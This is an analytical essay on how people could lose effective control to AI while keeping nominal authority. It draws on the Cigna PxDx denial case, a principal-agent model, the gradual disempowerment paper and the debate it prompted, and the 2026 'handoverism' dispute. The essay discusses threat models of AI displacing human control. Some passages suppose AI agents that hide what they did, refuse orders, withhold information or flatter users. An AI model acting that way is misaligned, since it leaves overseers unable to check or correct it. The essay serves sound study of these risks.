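# How people could lose control to AI while keeping formal authority

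## The difference between holding an office and deciding

A person can hold the recognised right to make a decision while someone else, or a machine, determines what happens. Kings have reigned while ministers governed, and shareholders own companies that managers run. Similarly, as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take on more of the work of firms, armies and governments, people could keep their offices, shares and votes but have less and less influence on the results, without any machine seizing power. Writers on AI risk call the broad form of this process gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes it as a loss of human influence through delegation and dependence, which need not begin with a disaster.

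### A signature on a denial letter

In everyday life, the person with the right to make a decision often only signs it. In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed a doctor's guess that his patient Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician in Maryland, was short of vitamin D. Cigna, the insurer that managed van Terheyden's company health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter.

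ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined internal Cigna records with The Capitol Forum and reported in 2023 how such letters came about. Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software compared claims with the list and flagged the mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Over two months of 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 in a single month.

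Cigna called this description "incorrect". It said that the system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that no patient goes without care because its reviews come after treatment. Patients have sued, and in its answer Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx, and it treated the 1.2-second figure as an allegation. Courthouse News reported that the judge let other parts of the case proceed because Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. No court has yet tried the facts. The two sides were still taking depositions when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed]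 Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, and their proposed timetable runs into May 2027.

If the reporting is right, the doctors had the right to decide and did not decide. The software did not decide either. PxDx was a lookup list written by people, and it was far simpler than anything now called AI. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, drew up the list with his team, and Cigna officials later extended it. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage, which the company was then paying for without looking at the file. They estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save roughly $2.4 million, and they added the test. In doing so, they decided to refuse those claims years before many of the patients were ill.

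### What it takes to decide

*Nominal authority* is the recognised right to decide, which can come from an office, a vote, a share or an approval button. A person has it whether or not they shape the outcome. *Effective control* is the ability to change what happens, and it requires much more than a title.

Deciding takes information. The doctors who signed PxDx denials saw no patient records, according to former employees, and two of those doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. Deciding also takes time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who did read the files that nurses had prepared for her. She found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases. In one case, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy and a nurse had listed the mother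 as the patient. Day corrected the entry, which prevented an almost certain denial. She had the files and the training to decide, but Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent, and Day says that in 2020 her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

Skill is a separate requirement, because a clerk with the complete file and plenty of time still could not say whether a blood test was warranted. The office holder also needs the power to stop or reverse a decision while it still matters, and people or machines must carry out the order. Van Terheyden's case eventually met all of these requirements. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying he had no documented history of vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. He then took the case to an outside reviewer, who read the medical record and found the test justified. The reviewer had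 the record, the time, the medical knowledge and the right to overturn the refusal, and Cigna complied and paid. The process took seven months from the test, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call oversight that lacks these things "fictional human oversight". They say a reviewer needs incentives as well as time, expertise, evidence and authority. Incentives belong on that list. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, and a doctor who stopped to open files would have looked slower on it.

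Regulators and companies often say that a supervised system has a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, each of its decisions. In ordinary speech, by contrast, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, normally without expecting them to act. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to early engineering diagrams of remotely controlled machines, in which sensor readings went to a person and the person's commands went back to the motors, forming a control loop. Wilson and colleagues argue that a system that sorts claims or loan applications has no such return path, and that calling it a loop hides important questions, such as whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits for an instruction. PxDx looked strict on that point because a doctor signed off every batch, but the sign-off took only about a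 second per patient.

The same formula is in use today with much more capable software. Since January 2026, patients in six American states who have traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people, have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a human clinician must review every denial. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the companies can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, though they forfeit the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Within three months, the agency that runs Medicare had written to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. The payment terms, the appeals and the agency's monitoring are better evidence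 of who controls the outcome than the clinician's review, which reveals very little on its own.

### Why a sensible principal stops checking

Economists call someone who delegates a decision the *principal*, and whoever makes it on the principal's behalf the *agent*. The Medicare agency is a principal and its contractors are agents. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) suggests that a principal who signs without reading may be doing what is best for her, rather than being lazy or giving in to pressure from above.

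Aghion and Tirole's "formal authority" and "real authority" correspond to nominal authority and effective control. They observe that shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. At each level the superior could say no, but she doesn't if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because her own choice would probably be worse.

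The model needs only a few symbols. The principal studies a decision, and with probability E she learns enough to choose well. A good decision is worth B to her. Studying costs her kE²/2, so each further gain in certainty costs more than the last, and k measures how hard the checking is. When she has not learned enough she turns to the agent, which knows the options with probability e. The agent proposes what it prefers, and its choice suits her with probability α. If neither of them knows enough, nothing happens and she gets nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

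EB + (1 − E)eαB − kE²/2

The first term covers the cases in which she decides and the second those in which she signs the agent's proposal. Now suppose she studies a little harder. In the extra cases she gets B, where the agent would have brought her αeB on average anyway, so her gain is B(1 − αe) per unit of E. Her extra cost is kE per unit. She does best where gain and cost are equal:

E = B(1 − αe)/k

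She checks less as the agent grows more capable, as its preferences come closer to hers, as the stakes fall and as checking gets harder. (Aghion and Tirole allow any cost that climbs ever more steeply, and they let the agent choose its own e. Fixing both keeps the arithmetic short.)

Take B = 1 and k = 2.

| Situation | e | α | Principal's E | Cases the agent decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
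| Agent seldom knows the options | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 12% | 0.35 |
| Agent always knows the options | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.90 |
| α falls and she does not notice | 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.33 |
| α falls and she notices | 1 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.42 |

At the start the principal does most of the deciding, and in nearly half of all cases nobody knows enough to act. As the agent improves until it always knows the options, her best response is to cut her own checking from 0.41 to 0.05, and her payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.90. Partway through, at e = 0.6, she checks with E = 0.23 and gets 0.59. As long as α stays the same, any improvement in the agent raises her payoff, by αB(1 − E) per unit of e, so she would never get a higher payoff by stopping earlier.

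Suppose that α then drops to 0.3. The agent is as capable as before, but its choices now suit her only 30% of the time. A supplier may have changed its product, or the agent's own interests may have shifted. If she keeps checking at E = 0.05, her payoff is 0.33, slightly less than before the agent improved. If she had noticed the drop, she would have raised E to 0.35 and received 0.42.

A principal can therefore give up control through steps that are each sensible and still end up exposed. Her payoff falls by 0.57 in all, and noticing that the agent's goals had changed would have recovered only 0.09 of that. Most of the loss comes from depending on an agent whose goals no longer match hers, and no amount of checking worth doing would repair it. A principal who does notice is still better off than she was with the weak agent, so the model doesn't support the view that she should never have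 delegated.

She could miss the fall in α if she relied on the *override rate*, which is one figure people watch. This is the share of a system's recommendations that the responsible person changes or rejects. In the example, she overrules the agent only when she has studied the case and the proposal does not suit her. That happens in 0.5% of cases (5% × 10%) while α is 0.9, and in 3.5% (5% × 70%) after it has fallen. She still approves more than 96% of what the agent proposes, although the share of outcomes that suit her has dropped from about 90% to about 34%. Anyone who read only the approval log would see a small change. But among the few cases she examines, the share she rejects has risen from one in ten to seven in ten, and if she kept that count she would notice the change within a couple of hundred decisions. The bad outcome therefore requires that nobody keeps the count, or that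 her examinations are a formality, as they would be at 1.2 seconds a case.

Aghion and Tirole suggested measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warned that subordinates censor themselves when they expect a refusal. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that a record of unchanged approvals of an AI's recommendations is equally consistent with an excellent system and a review that is only a formality. One way they propose to tell the two apart is to plant errors among the recommendations and see how many the reviewers catch.

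The full paper also shows how ordinary working conditions lower E further. The first is overload, since a superior with many subordinates has less time to study each one's proposals. Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run organisation will always overload its superiors to some degree, because subordinates work harder when they expect less interference, and a superior who plainly has no time to interfere can convince them that she won't. The second is urgency. The sooner a product will be obsolete, the less a manager gains by delaying it for a proper review, so she reviews it only briefly. Similarly, company directors who wait for the annual report before they get involved usually have to accept it as it stands. The third is the difficulty of reversing a decision. If the agent may act first and undoing the result would itself do harm, the principal steps in only when leaving the decision in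 place would be worse for her. Examples include impeaching a president and mounting a hostile takeover.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the principal never loses her skill at checking. Her k stays at 2 however long the agent has done the work for her, so she can return to serious checking as soon as she discovers the problem. But people who stop practising a skill tend to lose it. If k rises to 10 while she is checking one case in twenty, then even if she notices the fall in α immediately, her best E is 0.07 and her payoff is 0.32, which is lower than the 0.35 she began with. Her correct response makes almost no difference. In economic terms this seems a small change to one parameter, but it may be the one that matters most for the argument about AI, because it turns a loss she could partly repair into one she could not.

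Aghion and Tirole also assume that a principal with formal authority can overrule the agent whenever she likes, and that the agent complies. If the agent delayed, hid what it had done or refused, E would no longer affect the outcome. The paper does allow the agent a milder kind of resistance, withholding information. An agent often knows things that would make the principal's checking easier, but it gains by sharing them only if it would do better under her choices than by taking its chances on getting its own way. An agent that always knows the options has no reason to help, unless its preferences and hers agree completely.

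The agent also cannot harm her, because its unsuitable choices are worth nothing to her on average, and never less. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote the harsher case in which α is strongly negative. If α were −0.5 and her checking stayed at 0.05, she would end at −0.43, far worse than if nobody had acted.

The model also leaves out competition, since its one principal sets E to suit herself. A firm whose rivals approve everything unread may lose customers if it checks carefully, and it may then check less than it would if it had no rivals.

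One simplification in the model points the other way, because it assumes the principal is always right once she has studied a case. Real reviewers sometimes replace a good decision with a bad one. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse. More human intervention therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, and a low override rate may be the right one.

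### What to ask of each case

Kings, shareholders, job-centre clerks and programmers who approve a coding agent's actions have little in common except that each has had the formal right to decide. We can compare them by asking the same few questions about each.

At Cigna the doctors held the title, but according to ProPublica the people who wrote the list made the decisions. The one who decides can easily be another person acting through a machine.

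An office holder may lose the power to decide because the agent knows more, as in the model, or because of force, a shortage of time, a rule about pay or a rival's speed. The cause determines what would restore that power.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegation from loss of control by whether the office holder could still check the decision or take it back. In their view, delegation alone is not a loss of control if people keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

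People who hold an office but leave most decisions to others are not necessarily worse off. The principal with the capable agent decided only one case in twenty and had never done better. At Cigna, the doctors who signed the denials kept their jobs, while the patients had to pay the bills.

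## The argument that AI could displace people without a takeover

Cigna's patients had some influence over their insurer. They could appeal, their employers could buy cover elsewhere, and the politicians who regulated insurers needed their votes and taxes. The argument for gradual disempowerment is that people could lose this kind of influence over companies, governments and culture as each comes to depend on them less. The argument requires only that machines become cheaper and better than people at nearly all work, including making decisions, and that firms and governments keep choosing whatever works best for them.

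### Two earlier versions

In his book *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec optimistically predicted that fully automated firms would outcompete firms that still employed people. Governments would tax the automated firms and pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. Moravec didn't much mind what came after that, because he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children. But the pensions depend on somebody continuing to enforce the laws and taxes when no firm or government needs the pensioners.

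Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning is good at pursuing what people can measure, but much of what they want is hard to measure. A police force that asks an AI to reduce reported crime may get fewer reports but no less crime. In his scenario, people at first notice such gaps and correct the target. But as more of society runs on systems like this, the corrections get harder to design, and the people who would design them rely on the same systems for their information. Eventually nobody can change society's course. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and contrasted it with a sudden breakdown in which influence-seeking AI systems take control.

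In Christiano's version, the problem starts with AI that pursues the wrong target. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) locates the problem in institutions instead, and argues that people could lose out even if each AI did what its developer or owner wanted.

### The six claims

The argument runs in six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
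2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems run on human work and human thought. The second influence is easy to overlook, since no society has ever been without it.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
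5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues call that an existential catastrophe.

Few people would dispute the first claim, and social media companies that profit from keeping people scrolling are a familiar example of the fourth. The argument depends mostly on the third claim, but it is not obvious that a vote counts for less because the voter has no job.

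Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have needed taxes from workers, soldiers who fight and officials who carry out orders, and all of these people can refuse. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may not do it. Companies need staff and customers. Culture has also depended on people staying alive and reasonably well, since a belief that regularly ruined its followers would run out of people to spread it. Votes and laws have worked while institutions needed people in these ways, and nobody knows how well they would work otherwise. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, concedes that bureaucracies and corporations could always push people aside, but says they had to keep some people healthy and content enough to run them, which gave those people bargaining power.

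History supports this only loosely. Slave economies depended on the work of slaves and treated them atrociously, so being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Rich democracies support pensioners and people too ill to work, so it is not always necessary either. But pensioners vote and have working children, and most workers expect to retire. No country has yet had a population in which hardly anyone's work mattered, although some states that live on oil revenue are partly in that position.

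People's current control is also easy to exaggerate. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to switch off a particular data centre, they could not reliably make it happen, and certainly not quickly, because the law protects the company. The claim should therefore be that people would lose much of their modest influence, which is easier to believe than that they would lose control of civilisation.

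### How the influence would go

Competition is the main cause of displacement in the paper. A manager who approves each decision an AI proposes earns her salary while the AI makes frequent mistakes for her to catch. Once it makes fewer mistakes than she does, her approval mostly adds delay, and a rival company that drops the step can quote a price or ship an order sooner. This can happen without anyone at either company wanting to displace people. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to feel the same pressure from other governments, until human decision-making looks like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

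Spending on human skills would fall too. Employers and governments pay for training and education partly because skilled people produce more. If a government expects AI to do a job before today's students can qualify for it, it has less economic reason to teach them, and may cut funding years before the AI is good enough. People would then find it harder to check the AI's work or take it back. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out this increase in the difficulty of checking.

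In government, ministers might begin by asking an AI which bill would achieve their aim, then ask it to draft the bill, while officials ask it what existing law requires. Because an AI can keep track of far more clauses and exceptions than a lawyer, the statutes may grow until no person can follow them unaided. Legislators would still vote on every bill and judges would still sign the rulings, so humans "would nominally maintain sovereignty", in the paper's words, while AI systems did much of the work of applying the law. People may also come to get most of their news, entertainment and company from AI, and so have less influence over what the next generation believes.

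These changes would reinforce one another. Firms that earn more from AI have more to spend on lobbying for lighter rules, and lighter rules let them earn more. People who talk to AI all day may come to think it fair that AI should own property or hold office. One co-author says his main fear is that the idea of handing as much power as possible to AI, as quickly as possible, will win the public debate. This worries him more than the possibility that governments will fail to pay people a basic income.

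The obvious remedy for lost wages is to tax the AI economy and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would leave the state to support people while it was losing its own reasons to care about them. When Kulveit repeated the point in an online discussion, a critic replied that all property already depends entirely on the state, so nothing would change. A co-author made the good point that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Property has always depended on the state, but most people have had wages to fall back on.

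### Comfortable and powerless, or worse

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, and may be much richer than today, but have less and less influence over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

To explain how the relative kind could turn into the absolute kind, Duvenaud imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who honestly argue for their interests. But all the important business happens in the city, and because the representatives spend their time on the monkeys, they can't make money as fast as people who work for themselves. Over time they become a small constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they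 go broke paying rent, though nobody in the story hates them. Duvenaud calls this the closest simple analogy he has found and invites people to say where it fails.

One possible flaw in the argument is that keeping people alive would cost relatively little. In a vastly richer economy, food, housing and medicine for everyone now living would take a tiny share of output, so a few rich people or one moderately generous government could pay for all of it. A defender of the argument replied that the rich might prefer to spend the resources on something else, particularly if they had come to believe that machines should succeed humanity. That is possible, but people would then starve because someone with the means to feed them chose not to, whereas the argument describes a slow drift that nobody intended. The claim that people would lose ground relative to AI is much easier to defend than the claim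 that they would be unable to survive.

### Would people still own everything?

The fullest criticism came from Tom Davidson, who studies AI and the concentration of power at the research organisation Forethought. He published rough notes on the paper in 2025, and Kulveit and his co-authors replied underneath. Davidson liked much of the paper, including the point that culture has so far had to keep people productive, but he found the economic argument unconvincing. He argued that if human work loses its value and wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the machines, land and companies. These owners could have superhuman AI invest for them, much as savers now use fund managers. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

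Kulveit answered that it is hard to hold a share of everything while an economy changes radically, because much of the new wealth may arise in firms that no index fund yet holds. A co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice. Anthropic later went public, in November 2026, but small savers had already missed years of its growth. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud made a similar point about the English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution. They could see what was happening, but they mostly failed to share in the new wealth.

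These replies show that many owners could fall behind, but not that all of them would. The industrial wealth that aristocrats missed out on went to other people, and a rule that keeps small savers from investing in a private company keeps an AI out at least as firmly. Davidson accepts that the economic forces in the paper "strongly point towards significant concentration of economic power among humans", and judging by this exchange, they don't point to anything beyond that. That concentration would still be a drastic change for anyone who lives on wages and owns little.

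Kulveit has a better reply: owning something is different from directing it. Income can flow in a person's name while others decide how to earn and spend it, as with the taxes Britain collects in its king's name. An owner whose AI manages his whole fortune would have nominal authority over it, but he would have effective control only if he could understand what the AI was doing and change it. Davidson thinks he would lack that control only if the AI were badly misaligned. The two sides agree about who would hold the shares, but they disagree about how far an owner can trust an agent he cannot check.

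### Would the people at the top let it happen?

Davidson's main objection concerns the leaders of the few countries and companies that dominate AI. He says dozens of people control these countries and companies, and he asks why they would compete so fiercely, or let culture drift so far, that they lost their own power. Ordinary citizens might become irrelevant, but a small group would still be in charge, which he would call a concentration of power.

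Kulveit rejects the idea that dozens of people would be in control. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or a large corporation is often closer to its servant, who gets status and money for doing what the institution needs. He then considers whom a government's AI would serve. If it serves the state as a whole, no official can redirect it, and people end up approving what it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would fight.

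This is a real dilemma for anyone who relies on "aligned" AI without saying whom it is aligned to. In response, Davidson asked why the heads of government wouldn't see the problem coming and adjust the AI's goals, and why an AI that serves the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's dilemma partly answers the first question, because in a republic no single person is entitled to adjust the goals. The second is harder, but Duvenaud offers a possible answer elsewhere. He imagines a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI after a quarrel over whether it should put world peace or domestic interests first. The AI is given a confused mix of both goals. Factions then compete to edit its instructions, and it ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised. This story is plausible, but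 the factions are made up of people, and the winners may well keep their power.

Davidson also expects leaders to cooperate, because there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate and keep their promises. A co-author of the paper replied that the parties must still divide the gains from cooperation, and there is usually no obviously correct way to do so. Two countries may both prefer a treaty to an arms race and still fail to sign one, because each holds out for the treaty that favours it. Duvenaud wonders whether AI diplomats would settle an arms race or compete to be the first to commit to positions they could not abandon. For him, the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together, and he isn't certain which.

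Davidson himself raised another obstacle while trying to make the strongest case for the other side. Before one country's AI could trust a promise from another's, it would have to inspect that system's training data and code. The second country will refuse, fearing that the inspector will pass secrets home, and nobody can verify that the inspector can be trusted either. Arms control negotiators have faced versions of this problem for decades and have sometimes solved them. The exchange therefore leaves coordination an open question, and Davidson's confidence that it would be easy looks premature.

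The same co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly give up the future. Someone could accept a deal in which "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", and after that his AI does as it pleases with what he leaves behind. If enough people take such deals, the others must follow or lose their place. Davidson objected that the story tacitly assumes misaligned AI, since a leader with a loyal AI could have it represent him indefinitely. The co-author disagreed, saying that people with loyal AI still face trade-offs and often choose the short term.

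The co-author is right that misaligned AI need not cause the bad choice. Davidson's notes mention a group that accepts a 1% higher risk of doom in return for a 5% gain in status over twenty years, and a world with about twenty leading AI companies. Suppose that each of the twenty takes that deal and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The gains in status largely cancel, because the companies cannot all rise above one another. Each company could have an honest AI that told it exactly what it was risking, and each could still accept. A binding agreement would prevent this, so the problem is again one of coordination. But the risk the companies accept in this example still comes from misaligned AI.

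### Would an honest AI warn them?

Davidson argues that leaders would have truthful, superhuman advisers who could tell them that their present course led to disaster. This is his most attractive argument, because no earlier elite had such advisers. The replies mostly focused on the people receiving the advice, since political leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. Another defender of the paper imagined an obedient AI that truthfully tells its owner it can build a more useful successor, but with only a 90% chance that the successor will be aligned. The owner may go ahead despite the warning.

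Truthful AI might also be scarce. Arguing the other side's case, Davidson described a scenario in which companies find that customers prefer flattery and that honest answers about the dangers of AI make the companies look bad. They gradually stop selling systems that give such answers, and perhaps stop using them internally. He did not think this very likely, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to subjects they can't check. Duvenaud expects a milder problem, in which people know that their AI is biased on some subjects but keep relying on it, as they do with Wikipedia, because most of them have no better source.

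Warnings would probably work best against the worst outcomes. A leader has every reason to act if he hears that he and his family will starve, but may not act if he hears that people in 2100 will be rich and have little say. One participant in the discussion drew this distinction, suggesting that AI advisers were more likely to fail to warn adequately about relative disempowerment. Davidson's argument therefore counts heavily against absolute disempowerment but less against relative disempowerment.

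He also concluded that because the process is slow, people could deal with problems as they appeared, with better AI to help them. He contrasted this with a violent takeover, where the first clear sign may come too late. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it assumes that people keep the means to respond, whereas the paper predicts that they will lose skill and bargaining power. People who notice a problem after ten years may be less able to fix it than if they had noticed it after one.

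### How much depends on misaligned AI

Davidson concluded that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved technical alignment were about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that whether the argument holds depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks it holds for the AI he had in mind, which does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts among those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. If "aligned" means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after knowing more and thinking longer, he agrees that the problem disappears, since a world run by such AI would by definition be going well. Davidson understood the weaker definition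 and still disagreed. If AI met it, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

This is a substantive disagreement about whether many AI systems, each faithful to its own developer or owner, would add up to a society that serves people in general. Markets and arms races give some reason for doubt, since participants often pursue their own interests competently and still get a result that none of them wanted. Davidson can answer that governments already restrain many such races, and that faithful AI would make restraint easier.

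One popular proposal is to give every person their own AI representative. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025), Kulveit says this would help somewhat but not enough, because states and corporations also have goals, as do, to some extent, ideologies that shape what their followers do. A citizen with a highly capable AI representative would face a tax authority, an employer and a political movement that also had highly capable representatives, often with far more computing power.

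Davidson also doubts that mildly misaligned AI would stay that way. Displacement would take years, and in that time people could set millions of fast AI researchers to work on alignment. If those researchers were loyal enough to do the job properly, each generation would make the next more loyal. If they were not, the danger would soon resemble the more familiar one of AI working against people. He allows that mild misalignment could last if the remaining problem were hard, or if companies saw no profit in solving it.

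Davidson says his ten-to-one estimate is a guess. Even if it is right, it may not justify neglecting the risk. If the more familiar catastrophes had a 20% chance between them, total disempowerment with alignment solved would have about a 2% chance, which is high for an outcome that severe. A co-author of the paper complained that Davidson had set the bar too high by asking whether the risk was as plausible as the others, when it only had to be plausible enough to deserve attention. Davidson accepted the criticism and changed his wording. He still has the stronger case on the substance here, because the paper makes it credible that most people could lose influence while AI obeys its owners, but does much less to explain how the owners would lose theirs.

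### Whether handing over would be bad

All of this assumes that people should want to keep control, which Davidson doubts. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that AI that was well aligned with human interests could govern better on every count. Refusing to let it do so might be "a grave mistake". He compares human leaders in a world of superhuman AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions. He also thinks that handing over decisions could increase people's effective control, because more of what they wanted would happen.

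This argument has some merit. A patient who lets a good surgeon decide how to operate gets more of what she wants than one who insists on directing the operation. But she chose the surgeon, and she can get a second opinion or leave. Someone who gets good results from an arrangement she can't alter has been lucky in her agent and, like the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, is vulnerable if the agent's preferences change. Davidson's case is therefore strongest for decisions that people can take back from AI.

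Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, defended a peaceful loss of power even without that condition. He argued that groups often decline in relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost power this way through the Industrial Revolution, and he said hardly anyone now thinks that was bad. In his view, a gradual transfer to AI could be similar from an impartial standpoint. Another commenter suggested that people might mind less if they came to see AI systems as persons too. Duvenaud jokingly asked for all the commenter's stuff, since a change of values would make that desirable as well. The objection is serious, because people could make any outcome acceptable by learning to like it. Whether AI systems would give weight to human interests in return is a separate question. In Barnett's example, the aristocrats lost power to other people, who let most of them keep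 their houses and gave them the same vote as everyone else.

By the autumn of 2026, people were publicly debating whether to deliberately entrust humanity's future to AI, an idea called "handoverism". The writer Ruxandra Teslo attacked it in *Handing over humanity* (2026) after spending three weeks in San Francisco. A researcher at a large AI company had casually told her that he saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI once superintelligence existed. He didn't prefer that outcome, but he thought it was better than everyone dying. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had first determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned.

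Teslo asks how anyone could determine that, what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also finds no good account of how people would remain useful to one another. Her point about consent holds even if Alexander is right about everything else. A small group, most likely in one city, would judge the AI safe and make an irreversible choice for billions of others. Davidson's comparison with a child does not address this, because parents do not normally get their authority by appointing themselves as the wisest people available.

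Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that people don't want a handover. But in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he says that apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, a company that builds such systems while promising to keep people in charge has not explained how it will keep that promise.

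On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios described a split in the industry in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). It reported that some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions from humans. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

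Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day in a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Connor Williams argued that it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company, that Amodei supports a handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support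 a handover, which is one observer's impression rather than a survey result.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks does not settle the concern that Kulveit and colleagues raised, because they predict that people will hand over tasks one at a time, each for a good reason, and that drafting a law or advising a minister will look like one more task. Anthropic said that its Claude models had written more than 90% of its code by September 2026 and were speeding up work on the next model. Amodei acknowledged that society might need to slow or stop some uses of AI, to soften the loss of jobs and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself. Such limits would directly affect this gradual handover, provided that companies and governments kept to them even when their rivals were tempted not to.

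## Living without wages: automated economies and oil states

Most adults who don't work today live on other people's work. A retired teacher may draw a state pension funded by workers' taxes and a private pension funded by the profits of the companies that employ those workers. If machines did nearly all the work, people could still receive both kinds of income. They could own some of the machines, land and companies and live on the returns, or a government could tax the owners and hand out the money. A government could also own capital itself and pay every resident a dividend.

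Private capital alone would leave many people with almost no income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), which covers a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, reports that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half hold about 2%. The top 1% hold about a third, worth nearly $60 trillion, so the bottom half's share must be around $3.6 trillion. That averages about $55,000 for each of some 66 million households, much of it in their homes. A 5% return would bring in less than $3,000 a year. Most people would therefore need transfers, unless returns became enormous or somebody gave them capital first.

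### How much income still comes from work

The *labour share* is the part of national income that people receive for working rather than for owning things. In American businesses outside farming, it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It was 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

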